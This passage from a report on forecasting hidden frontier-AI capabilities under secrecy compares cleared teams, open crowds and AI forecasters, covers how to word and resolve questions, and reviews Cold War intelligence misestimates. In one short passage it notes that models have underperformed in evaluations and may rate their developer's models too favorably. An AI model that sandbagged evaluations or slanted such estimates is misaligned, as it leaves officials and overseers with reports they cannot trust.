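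The crowd can also be biased, and on AI questions this bias often pushes its forecast in the same direction as not knowing the secret does. Suppose, still in the third row, that outsiders are 22 points too low because they don't know about the hidden model and another 20 points too low because they underestimate AI. The errors add up to 42 points before squaring, so the crowd loses 0.42² = 0.176 instead of 0.22² = 0.048.

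The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an open survey in which 413 people made forecasts about AI in 2025. Scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, rose faster than the group's combined forecast. Three of the project's staff, who follow AI closely, did especially well on that question and placed 10th, 16th and 41st overall. But each of them expected too much progress on a different benchmark, so relying on specialists may only replace the crowd's bias with another.

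### Small groups of proven forecasters

Choosing more accurate forecasters can reduce error as much as recruiting a crowd. If ten forecasters have a σ of 0.15 instead of 0.25, their error at a correlation of 0.5 is 0.0124, about the same as the thousand outsiders' error. Good Judgment found its superforecasters by scoring people's forecasts. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* notes that they were not an intended outcome of the project. A cleared pool can't select people this way if nobody scores their forecasts.

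Some of the clearest recent evidence on group size comes from contests that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs for automated forecasters, or bots. In spring 2026, it formed teams from the best bots and compared them with ten professional human forecasters. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Beyond ten, scores fell until teams reached about 50 bots. The summer contest showed the same pattern. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the top ten bots and −12.08 for all 274.

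The larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and Metaculus weighted every bot in a team equally. Giving more weight to bots with good records might have avoided much of the loss. Based on this result, an agency that plans to use a plain average or median would probably do better to admit only its ten best forecasters than to admit everyone with access.

It is less clear whether those ten should be specialists or generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. If specialists and generalists are equally accurate but make different mistakes, a mixed group should be more accurate than either alone.

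*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, about as many people as an agency might clear. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States built such a system by 2035. The forecasters' average was 28%, the experts' was 40%, and the combined figure was 34%. Participants barely changed their estimates after discussion, which may mean that they kept their independence or that they learned little from one another. The outcome isn't known yet, but the workshop does show that a small group can give a structured answer in an afternoon.

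Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do as well on long-term ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that people get little practice at long-range forecasting because the answers take years to arrive. They may also learn to expect slow change, which is a good rule for next month's news but may be a bad one for AI over ten years. Superforecasters are therefore a safer choice for a question about next quarter than for one about 2035.

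### What clearance does to a pool

Clearance selects people for being trustworthy with secrets, which is different from being good at forecasting. The US government normally clears only US citizens, which excludes many of the researchers who know frontier models best. The people who remain have often had the same training and worked in the same agencies, which probably makes their errors more correlated.

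Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts about government forecasting. One expected "ostensible 'experts'" to dominate a classified platform and thought experts were the least likely people to foresee sudden changes. The same person recalled "a fair amount of gaming" on a classified version. Another said that people had learned to treat classified information "as gospel". These are opinions from a few interviews, which can't show how common the problems are. But if experts dominated a pool and its members treated classified information as gospel, they would have highly correlated errors and a shared bias, and adding more members wouldn't fix either problem.

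Cleared people also have little spare time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* reports that earlier government tournaments had difficulty getting leaders to give busy analysts a reason to take part. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, an internal government platform, had about 200 regular forecasters a month out of 1,300 who had taken part. At the same 15% rate, a cleared pool of 60 would have about nine regular forecasters. An agency that wants ten should clear many more than ten people or give the ten time to forecast during their working week.

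Background checks for a high-level clearance can take months, so a specialist who starts the process today may be too late to help with a question that closes in six weeks. The delay does little harm if the specialist would only add one more forecast, since going from eight people to ten reduces the error only from 0.035 to 0.034 at a correlation of 0.5. It matters much more if the specialist would correct a mistake that everyone else is making. For example, a specialist in benchmarks might notice that a model's high score came from test problems in its training data. Agencies can prepare by clearing a reserve of specialists in advance. AI companies can move faster because they decide who may join their restricted projects.

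### Four ways to organize the forecasters

Using only a cleared team is the quickest way to forecast from secret evidence, and it reveals the least about the organization's concerns. But nobody outside the team can challenge a mistaken reading of the evidence. An open crowd is much easier to recruit and can publish its reasoning, but it may spend weeks estimating something a cleared official could look up.

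Running both groups in parallel gives the organization two forecasts, each made without knowledge of the other. Suppose the groups are equally accurate, each with an error of 0.0344, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the two forecasts reduces the error to 0.0344 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.026, a quarter less than either group's alone. The gap between the forecasts is also useful. If the cleared team says 70% and the crowd says 25%, either the secret information is important or one group has made a mistake, and an official can ask the cleared team which document accounts for the difference. If nobody can point to one, the team's confidence probably isn't based on the secret information.

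In a two-stage design, the open crowd forecasts first. The cleared team then adjusts that forecast using the secret evidence and writes down why. The organization can publish the first forecast, classify the second, and score both to learn over time whether the team's adjustments help. If the open forecasts average a Brier score of 0.19 over many questions and the adjusted ones average 0.16, the adjustments have improved the average score by 0.03.

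This fits what officials told Perry World House. Nearly all wanted analysts who disagree with a crowd forecast to explain why. Some members of its working group wanted to go further and require analysts to include the crowd forecast in their reports, but others worried that this would make analysis too rigid. Having analysts explain in writing why they depart from the forecast is a reasonable compromise, since it leaves them free to disagree.

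A team that starts from the crowd's forecast may stay too close to it. If public evidence supports 20% and secret evidence supports 80%, a team that moves only halfway stops at 50%. That alone gives a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, nearly three times the error of the cleared pool working by itself. To avoid this, each member can write down a private forecast from the secret evidence before seeing the crowd's. This takes a little more time, but the two-stage design then includes most of a parallel one.

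Perry World House recommends that the US intelligence agencies run both a classified and an unclassified platform, possibly open to allies. It argues that the unclassified platform would attract more people, raise fewer security concerns and discourage analysts from relying only on secrets. That platform could also help identify accurate forecasters elsewhere in government, who could then be given clearances. The recommendation is based on interviews and a working group rather than a trial of the designs, so it is better evidence of what officials would accept than of which design is most accurate. The calculation above also supports running both, because an agency can't know beforehand how much secret information should change each forecast.

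The Federation of American Scientists suggests a variation in which each agency makes an estimate from its own intelligence and a shared platform combines the estimates. This could help with compartmented intelligence, because an agency can often share a probability more safely than the report behind it. A probability of 97%, though, would still reveal a lot.

### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. According to Penn Global's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in about the first year. The site had 30 to 40 questions open at a time, on subjects from Arctic sea ice to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It ranked people by accuracy and gave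 them no other reward.

Forecasters were allowed to use only public information, so one site could serve people with very different clearances without anyone having to check who was allowed to see what. But the site couldn't officially use the secrets that some of its members knew. The rule must also have been hard to enforce, because analysts can't forget a report they have read. A sudden change in one analyst's forecast could still have given something away.

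Perry World House considers Cosmic Bazaar a possible model for the United States, praising its wide use, the variety of its forecasters and their anonymity. The Perry World House white paper gives no accuracy figures, so its evidence is about participation. That evidence is still useful because the US efforts failed for bureaucratic reasons.

By February 2023, Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters. That month it joined a parallel trial with INFER, a US forecasting program with a public platform that is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. INFER (2023) announced that the two would separately post identical questions on subjects including AI and biofuels, then compare the results. Cosmic Bazaar's officials and INFER's public forecasters both worked from public information, so a difference in their results would reflect who was forecasting, not access to secrets. An agency could also measure the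 effect of secrets by adding a third group of officials who had the secret evidence. The difference between the two groups of officials would mostly reflect that evidence.

There is little public evidence of whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running in late 2026. In August 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) sought potential suppliers of ready-made software to combine numerical forecasts on high-priority questions. This suggests the British government was still interested in crowd forecasting then, but it may have been planning to replace the site.

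### AI forecasters inside a closed network

AI forecasters weaken the old reason for choosing between a small pool with access to secrets and a large crowd without it. An agency can install a model on a closed network and run hundreds of copies without clearing hundreds of people. The copies can also read every document, which busy analysts don't have time to do.

They are now accurate enough for this to matter. In the Metaculus contest of spring 2025, the professionals beat the team of top bots by 20 points per question. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and, as Wilson reports, to 0.26 points that summer, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found AI systems in five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, on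 August 20, and they finished first and second in September. (de Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares constantly improving AI with superforecasters' answers from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, however, because people and bots answered the same new questions.

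Moving these systems onto a closed network may reduce their accuracy somewhat. Metaculus reports that the winning bot in spring 2026 used several online news and search services, which a closed network would cut off. Staff would have to bring in approved copies of the news regularly. The model itself may be easier to move. Lightning Rod (2026), a company that sells forecasting models, says its latest one runs on a single AI chip and customers can run it privately.

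AI forecasters can also help measure how much a secret improves forecasts. An agency can give one copy of a model the public file and another copy both the public and secret files, then compare their scores once the answers are known. Because the copies share no memory, this avoids a problem with testing people, who can't forget a secret once they've read it. The result would show how much the secret helps that model, which may differ from how much it helps an analyst, but the agency could test hundreds of old questions in a day. It would need questions whose answers weren't in the model's training data.

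The main weakness of using many copies of one model is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging a thousand copies reduces the error only from 0.0625 to 0.0563. Using models from different developers should help more. One entrant in the Metaculus contest included Grok in its bot's group of models because Grok's errors were less correlated with the others', and the bot placed 11th in the spring. Different models still share much of their training data, so the correlation between their errors is unlikely to be close to zero.

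AI forecasters do worse on some of the questions that matter most here. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September. The bots' instructions may be part of the cause. Metaculus tells all the bots it runs itself that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most news questions, but on AI progress it could lead all of these bots to underestimate how fast things will change.

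Models have also been weaker on conditional questions, such as whether attacks will increase if a company releases a model without safeguards. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was improving at these but still behind the best superforecasters.

A model may also have to forecast what its own successor or a closely related model can do. It could share that model's weaknesses, or its training could have taught it to describe its developer's products too favorably. Models have sometimes underperformed during evaluations, so an agency can't assume that one will give an honest estimate of a related model's abilities. It would be safer to use forecasters from several developers, remove the evaluated model's name from the files and keep some human forecasters in the pool.

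### Which design to use

The suggestions in the table below assume that the organization can publish the question without revealing the secret. If it can't, the best choice is a cleared team with AI forecasters on a closed network. No study has compared all these designs on the same questions, so the suggestions rest mainly on how much the secret should move the forecast and how long each group needs.

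| Type of fact | Horizon | Time available | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something already on record, such as a secret test score | Present | Hours or days | Cleared team, with AI forecasters as a check |
| Something already on record | Present | Weeks | Cleared team and open crowd in parallel, with more weight on the cleared team |
| A capability that nobody has tested | Present | Weeks | Test it, and have both groups forecast the result in the meantime |
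| When a model will reach a nearby threshold | Up to 3 months | Days | Cleared team adjusts an existing open forecast and gives written reasons |
| When a model will reach a nearby threshold | Up to 3 months | Weeks | Both groups in parallel |
| A decision that people haven't yet made, such as a government's response | Up to a year | Weeks | Open baseline, then adjustment by a cleared team |
| The general pace of AI progress | Several years | Weeks or months | Open crowd that includes AI specialists, with a cleared team checking for secret evidence that the pace has changed |

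## Writing questions that do not give away the secret

An organization that asks the public for forecasts has to publish the question, and the wording may reveal what the organization knows. Suppose that in July 2026 someone at OpenAI had posted "Will Astra reach the Critical level by September 1?" on a public forecasting site. Readers would have learned that the company had a model with that name and that somebody there thought it might be close to the top level. A second problem is that the answer may still be secret after the deadline, leaving forecasters with no score or a wrong one. Solving one problem often makes the other worse, because a precise question is easier to settle but usually reveals more.

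Even the choice of subject can reveal what an agency knows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the agency has intelligence about a dangerous model at a foreign developer. Suppose also that the agency would post a question about that developer 80% of the time if it had such intelligence and 20% of the time if it didn't. When the question appears, the outsider should raise the 10% to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If the agency instead posts the same question about every major developer every quarter, whatever it knows, the question's appearance reveals nothing.

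### From the decision to the wording

A question writer should start with the decision the forecast will inform. An official deciding whether to speed up repairs to government networks needs to know about any model that attackers could soon use, including undisclosed ones. A company's security chief may only need to know about the company's next model. The Federation of American Scientists notes that IARPA's earlier tournaments instead favored questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy.

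The question should next specify the capability and the test. "Cyber capability" could mean finding flaws, writing exploits or running a whole attack, and a model may be good at only one of these. The question should also name the version of the test, since the people who write tests revise them.

The threshold and date are of little use unless the question also specifies the elicitation effort, which is the work testers put into getting a model's best performance. This includes the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and whether the safeguards are off. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into a target on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so the same model could pass or fail depending on a detail the question left out. Testing also takes time, so a question might cover any model that exists by June 30 and passes in tests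 completed by September 30.

The writer then names the people who will settle the question and the records they will use. This has to happen before anyone forecasts, or people may argue for whichever source suits them.

Finally, someone who doesn't know the secret should read the draft and write down what they would infer from it. Names and oddly specific numbers are the usual giveaways. A question about whether a model will break into 7 of 20 targets suggests that it has already broken into 6. Asking separately about 5, 10 and 15 targets reveals less and produces more forecasts to score.

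### The intelligence market's precise and vague questions

Stastny and Lehner wrote 71 precise questions and 28 vague ones for the US intelligence market. For their fictional report on two armed groups, the vague question is whether members of one group will seek to confront the other's militia. The precise question is whether a lethal confrontation, defined as at least 100 deaths within a week with at least ten on each side, will occur before January 1, 2014. Independent government reviewers edited the questions, mostly to improve the definitions.

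The precise question is easier to settle, but a clash that killed 60 people would count as "no" even though the report's concern was justified. The vague questions had no written rules, so the market's administrators used their own judgment to settle them. They settled all 28, and the market was about equally accurate on vague and precise questions. This is mildly encouraging for an organization that can't publish an exact threshold. But administrators can use news reports to settle a question about a militia clash, and there may be no such reports about a hidden model.

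The market's standard rule for settling questions accepted stories from named news outlets, and also accepted at least two independent "products or reports". Analysts use "product" to mean a written analysis, so the rule presumably allowed classified analyses. Administrators could also use sources such as Wikipedia, unless these contradicted the news outlets or several classified products. In a serious dispute, they could ask outside experts or void the question. They judged two of the study's original 105 questions impossible to settle.

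An organization forecasting AI capabilities could copy most of this, but should be careful about requiring public confirmation. The sample precise question required "a major news source" to confirm the clash, so a clash that only the intelligence agencies knew about would have counted as "no".

### How a public-only rule damages scores

An invented example shows how much harm such a rule can do. Four of ten developers have a model above some threshold, but only two of the four announce it before the deadline. An insider who has seen the test results forecasts 95% for each of those four and 5% for each of the other six. An outsider forecasts 20% for each of the ten, and a third person forecasts 100% for each.

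| How the questions are settled | Insider's Brier score | Outsider's | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 0.003 | 0.280 | 0.600 |
| Public record only, with hidden models counted as "no" | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.800 |
| Public record only, with unannounced cases voided | 0.003 | 0.640 | 0.000 |

The insider's forecasts were almost perfect but scored worse than the outsider's under the public-only rule, because each hidden model added a squared error of 0.9. An organization that gives more weight to people with good scores would then favor the less accurate forecaster. The insider would also learn to forecast publicity, because half of the four developers make an announcement and saying 50% for each would improve the insider's score to 0.10.

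Voiding the unannounced cases doesn't help, because it leaves only questions where the answer was "yes", and a forecaster who always says 100% then gets a perfect score.

If a question can only be resolved from public records, it should ask whether a developer has announced the model. The answer will then be correct, though people may misread a "no" as meaning that the developer doesn't have the model. Two of the eight developers that announced nothing had it, so a "no" still leaves a 25% chance that the developer does.

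### One question for three audiences

Here are three versions of the working example about a developer's cyber capability, written for an invented company called Northfield. The first is for a cleared pool:

> On June 30, 2027, will Northfield have a model, released or not, that meets the covered-model threshold on version 3 of the classified benchmark? Only tests completed by September 30 will count. Three cleared assessors will decide the answer from the agencies' test records.

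This is closest to what an official needs to know, but it excludes nearly everyone who understands Northfield's models. It also depends on Northfield giving the agencies access. Without it, there would be no test record, and the assessors would have to void the question or rely on weaker intelligence.

The second version is for the company's own staff:

> By June 30, 2027, will any Northfield model, including one restricted to a single project, build working attacks on at least 5 of the 20 targets in our browser test, with safeguards off and up to 50 attempts per target? Two testers from outside the project and an embedded evaluator will decide from the logs.

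Northfield can answer this question quickly, but its test may not match the government's. Staff who can't see the classified results can't tell whether passing their own test means the model is covered. The answer also provides no information about rivals. Unless Northfield asks the question routinely, staff outside the project may guess that something has happened.

The third version is for the public:

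> By June 30, 2027, will Northfield state publicly that one of its models has reached, or may have reached, the top level of cyber capability in its safety rules?

Anyone can check whether a company has announced that its model has a dangerous capability, but a company can have such a model and say nothing. It can also say out of caution that a model "may have" the capability, or rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra would have counted as "yes" while its staff were still unsure.

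Three well-informed groups could reasonably answer 60%, 45% and 20%. They would be answering different questions, so averaging the numbers would be a mistake.

### Forecasting a classified designation

A public question can ask whether the NSA's director will designate a Northfield model as a covered frontier model, but outsiders can't see what the designation means. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order doesn't publicly define the term, and that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A change in the designation could therefore reflect a new threshold rather than a more capable model.

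Outsiders may not learn of the designation either. DiMolfetta reports that in August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. Breaking Defense notes that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments, so a company might not know that officials had designated its model.

A forecaster should estimate each of these uncertainties separately. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Northfield has a highly capable model. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the model meets the secret threshold. If the model meets the threshold, there is a 90% chance that officials will designate it in time, and if they do, a 30% chance that the public will find out. The chance of a publicly known designation is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 13%. A minister who read 13% as the chance that Northfield had a dangerous model would greatly underestimate that chance.

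Publishing part of the standard would help. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the designation to export controls, which for decades have used published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could also publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review. A published threshold has weaknesses, especially if it is based on computing power. De Mooy notes that developers can stay just below such a limit, or improve a model afterwards with methods that need little computing.

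### Public proxies and sets of indicators

A public proxy is something visible that tends to accompany the hidden fact. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration, and that hours later Anthropic announced a limited release of Mythos 5. A question about whether a company will restrict a release at the government's request has a public answer, and "yes" suggests that officials were worried about the model.

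It isn't strong evidence of a particular capability, though. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, points to the administration's legal and political fight with Anthropic, so the administration may have had other motives. This proxy can also miss open models, since the framework does not restrict them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Proxies can also disappear. A forecaster who had planned to settle questions with CAISI's public assessments could not have done so after June.

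Using several indicators makes a forecast less dependent on any one of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried this in a public forecasting project called Foretell. CSET started with scenarios for 2025, listed the trends that would lead to each, and found measurable signs of those trends (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020). For rising tension between the United States and China, it used trade, visas for Chinese workers, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast indicators like these.

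CSET then compared each forecast with a projection of the past trend. The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. CSET divided this gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a departure from the trend of 0.9. The departures for the four indicators were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, an average of about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would have raised the average to 0.8. Page and colleagues decided against combining the trends into one number for each scenario, because that would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting the indicators.

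Early results were good. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* reports an average error of 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projections on the first 16 indicators to be settled. The sample was small, and some forecasters may have seen part of the data. In two of its biggest mistakes, the crowd expected Defense Department spending on AI to exceed the trend.

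A later CSET study suggests choosing indicators on which optimists and pessimists make different forecasts. An indicator on which the two sides agree won't help settle their argument. CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 people with a stake in the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, and compared their forecasts with those of nearly 400 public forecasters. The optimists and pessimists disagreed most clearly about public confidence in the military, the revenue of large technology companies and the value of those companies' defense contracts.

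For Northfield, the indicators might include the number of serious browser flaws fixed each quarter, the best open model's score at writing exploits, and the number of releases delayed at the government's request. An unusual rise in all three would be a reason to investigate further. But a rival's model could cause the same rise, and if Northfield keeps its secret well, the indicators may not change at all.

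Foretell later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed. Its archive lists 409 published questions, only 298 of which were scored, though some of the rest may still have been open when the program ended.

### Decoys and conditional questions

An agency can hide the question it cares about among decoys, which are similar questions that it doesn't need answered. The main drawback is that decoys take up forecasters' time. Under the earlier formula and assumptions, spreading a thousand outsiders evenly over ten questions raises the error on each only from 0.0126 to 0.0130, while spreading ten cleared people over five questions raises it from 0.034 to 0.047. Decoys therefore suit a large crowd much better than a small group.

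Decoy questions fail if officials treat the real question differently, for example by updating it more often. Decoys can also start rumors about companies that have done nothing unusual. Asking the same question about every developer on a regular schedule gives similar protection without deception.

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else is true. For example, the public could estimate the chance of a major cyberattack within a year if some developer has a model above the threshold, and the chance if none does. Suppose the estimates are 12% and 4%. An official who privately thinks there is a 90% chance that such a model exists can calculate the overall chance of an attack as 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 4% = 11.2%, without telling the public about the model.

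Nobody can score either forecast unless someone eventually learns whether the condition was true. The two forecasts may also differ for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, forecasters might expect more attacks in a world with such models because that world probably has more capable criminals too.

### Panels and delayed answers

A trusted panel can read the secret records and settle the question without publishing them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards behind the classified benchmark. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. They could also supply panel members, but they are less independent of the government than of the companies. They work under contracts with the department that includes the NSA.

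A panel can reveal a secret answer through the scores it publishes. If a forecaster is known to have said 70% and the panel publishes a Brier score of 0.09 for that forecast, anyone can work out that the answer was "yes". Publishing only the average over several dozen questions is safer. Outsiders still have to trust the panel, so it should record the reasons for its answers so that a later inspector can check them.

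Officials could also publish the answers after a delay. De Mooy wants annual unclassified statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. Forecasters could use these to settle questions about totals, though with so few leading developers, a total of one might identify the company. Forecasters would also have little chance to learn from such slow answers, since several generations of models come out in a year. Officials should set the release date in advance and apply it to every question, because otherwise they may release only the answers that suit them.

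*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays participants without using the true answer. The market may end at random after any forecast, and it pays most participants according to how well their forecasts match the last one, which is made by someone who has seen all the others. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes one randomized trial in which similar markets were as accurate as ordinary ones and another experiment in which they did slightly worse.

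This design is weak for forecasting hidden AI capabilities because, if no participant knows the secret, it pays them to agree with one another's guesses. An agency could have a cleared official make the last forecast, but then the payments would reveal what the official thought.

### Sealed forecasts

A sealed forecast lets a forecaster prove later what they predicted, and when, without revealing it now. The forecaster writes down the question, the probability, the date and a long random number. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 then turns this text into a string of 64 letters and digits, which the forecaster publishes. The same text always produces the same string, and no one knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find a different text that matches it. Once the secret is no longer sensitive, the forecaster publishes the text, and anyone can run the function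 to check it.

Without the random number, an outsider who guessed the rest of the text could instantly try all 101 whole percentages and see which one matched. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

Someone could still seal forecasts of both 10% and 90%, then open only the more accurate one. To prevent this, an organization can allow one numbered forecast per person per question, set a date for opening them all, and give any that stay closed the worst possible score. It should also publish the strings on a regular schedule, because a sudden batch would suggest that something had happened. Someone still has to find out the true answer before the forecasts can be scored.

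An agency can seal the definition of a question in the same way. It could publish a vague question about whether Northfield will have "a model with severe cyber capability", along with the hash of a precise, secret definition. Officials then couldn't change the definition after seeing the result, but the public's forecasts would partly be guesses about the definition.

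## How secret estimates of foreign weapons went wrong

Governments have been estimating other countries' hidden technology since the 1940s, and in many cases the facts are now public. In four well-known failures, US analysts underestimated Soviet progress toward a first atomic bomb and Soviet biological weapons, and overestimated Soviet missiles (the "missile gap") and Iraq's weapons in 2002. They were short of evidence in all four cases, but they also misjudged some of the evidence they had.

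### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, almost four years before the date US intelligence considered most likely. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the estimate changed. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, they doubted it would come before 1953. In a 1948 memo to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The agency repeated those dates five days before the test.

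It gave the 1953 date again on September 20, three weeks after the test. By then, filters on a US weather plane had picked up radioactive debris, and other officials had spent more than two weeks analysing it. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, blames the error on the analysts' isolation from scientific intelligence work.

The analysts had received a strong clue in late 1946. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union, and the order soon reached 30 tons a month. US companies made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. Calcium that pure is useful for making uranium metal, and shipping documents later showed it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. A June 1947 report concluded that the shipments pointed to two reactors for making plutonium, the explosive material in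 one type of atomic bomb. Lowenhaupt describes working on the case in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*.

The same report then dismissed this possibility because the Soviets supposedly had too little uranium. Steury writes that the calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the estimated reserves of 2,200 tons would have lasted about three years. The analysts decided that the Soviet program was going badly, rather than doubting the reserves figure, which came from prewar geological surveys. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Lowenhaupt calls the analysts' attitude "hubris" because they never considered that Soviet planners might know their own uranium supply better than Americans did.

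The report's worst case was much closer to the truth. It assumed that by June 1947 the Soviets had at most a small reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months after that reactor started, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, 32 months before the Soviet test. The American timetable was therefore a good guide to Soviet speed, and the worst case was five months late mainly because it counted from June 1947 instead of December 1946.

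After the test, the CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months". This was roughly true of the earliest date in the CIA's estimate but not of the most probable one. If the CIA had given a probability for each year, its director couldn't have chosen afterwards which date to defend.

Another clue before the test was a finished Soviet plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. A mid-1949 estimate, later published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, mentions the plant but suggests that the evidence might have been misread, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to put in it.

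Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to give later, less accurate dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the US bomb project, knew that a secret Allied trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. In November 1945, he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz publicly estimated five years in 1946.

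The uranium shortage did slow the Soviets, but Groves did not foresee how many resources Stalin would force into the project. The comparison involves only a handful of people, and Gordin thinks the physicists were partly right for the wrong reasons. None of these forecasts explicitly allowed for Soviet spies inside the US project, who, according to Burr, saved the Soviets a year or two.

Historians disagree about whether organizing nuclear intelligence better would have prevented the mistake. Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* blames the breakup of the centralized wartime system. *Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, replies that the Soviet Union was very hard to spy on and that the government had shut out scientists who might have challenged its assumptions. *The Office of Scientific Intelligence, 1949-68* (Weber, 1972), an internal CIA history, records that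 a 1949 review saw no good reason to keep the nuclear analysts apart from the agency's other scientific analysts. Merging the offices might have helped, but the Bitterfeld evidence had already reached the people who dismissed it.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957, and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief that many more were coming. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, also attributes the belief in a Soviet lead to Soviet secrecy, limited US intelligence collection and biased analysis.

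The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* contains the agencies' joint estimate of August 1960, which gave three competing forecasts for mid-1963. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the same agencies' forecasts for mid-1961. The agencies sharply reduced their figures in September 1961, after receiving much better evidence, as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows.

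| Source of the estimate | Soviet launchers, 1961 | Soviet launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Historians now usually put the true number in September 1961 at about four.

In August 1960, the agencies had not positively identified any operational Soviet launch site outside the test range. They had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were building missiles and had seen no troops training to use them. So they relied partly on reasoning about what Soviet leaders would want. They calculated how many missiles an attack on US bomber bases would require, but small changes in the assumptions changed the answer too much for it to be reliable.

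The Army's intelligence chief objected that the agencies were ignoring negative evidence. If the Soviets were building hundreds of launchers, someone should have seen more signs of them. The strength of this argument depends on how thoroughly the Americans had looked. The 1961 estimate assumed eight launchers at each new missile complex, so 150 launchers would have needed about 19 complexes. If each complex had a 20% chance of being photographed and recognized (an invented figure), the chance of missing all 19 would be 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%. The chance of missing a program with only two complexes would be 64%. Finding nothing would then be strong evidence against a large program but weak evidence against a small one.

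Analysts also had difficulty recognizing sites, because they learned only later that operational sites closely resembled the launchers at the test range. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes in the 1961 estimate were in places they hadn't suspected, and many of the suspected locations contained nothing.

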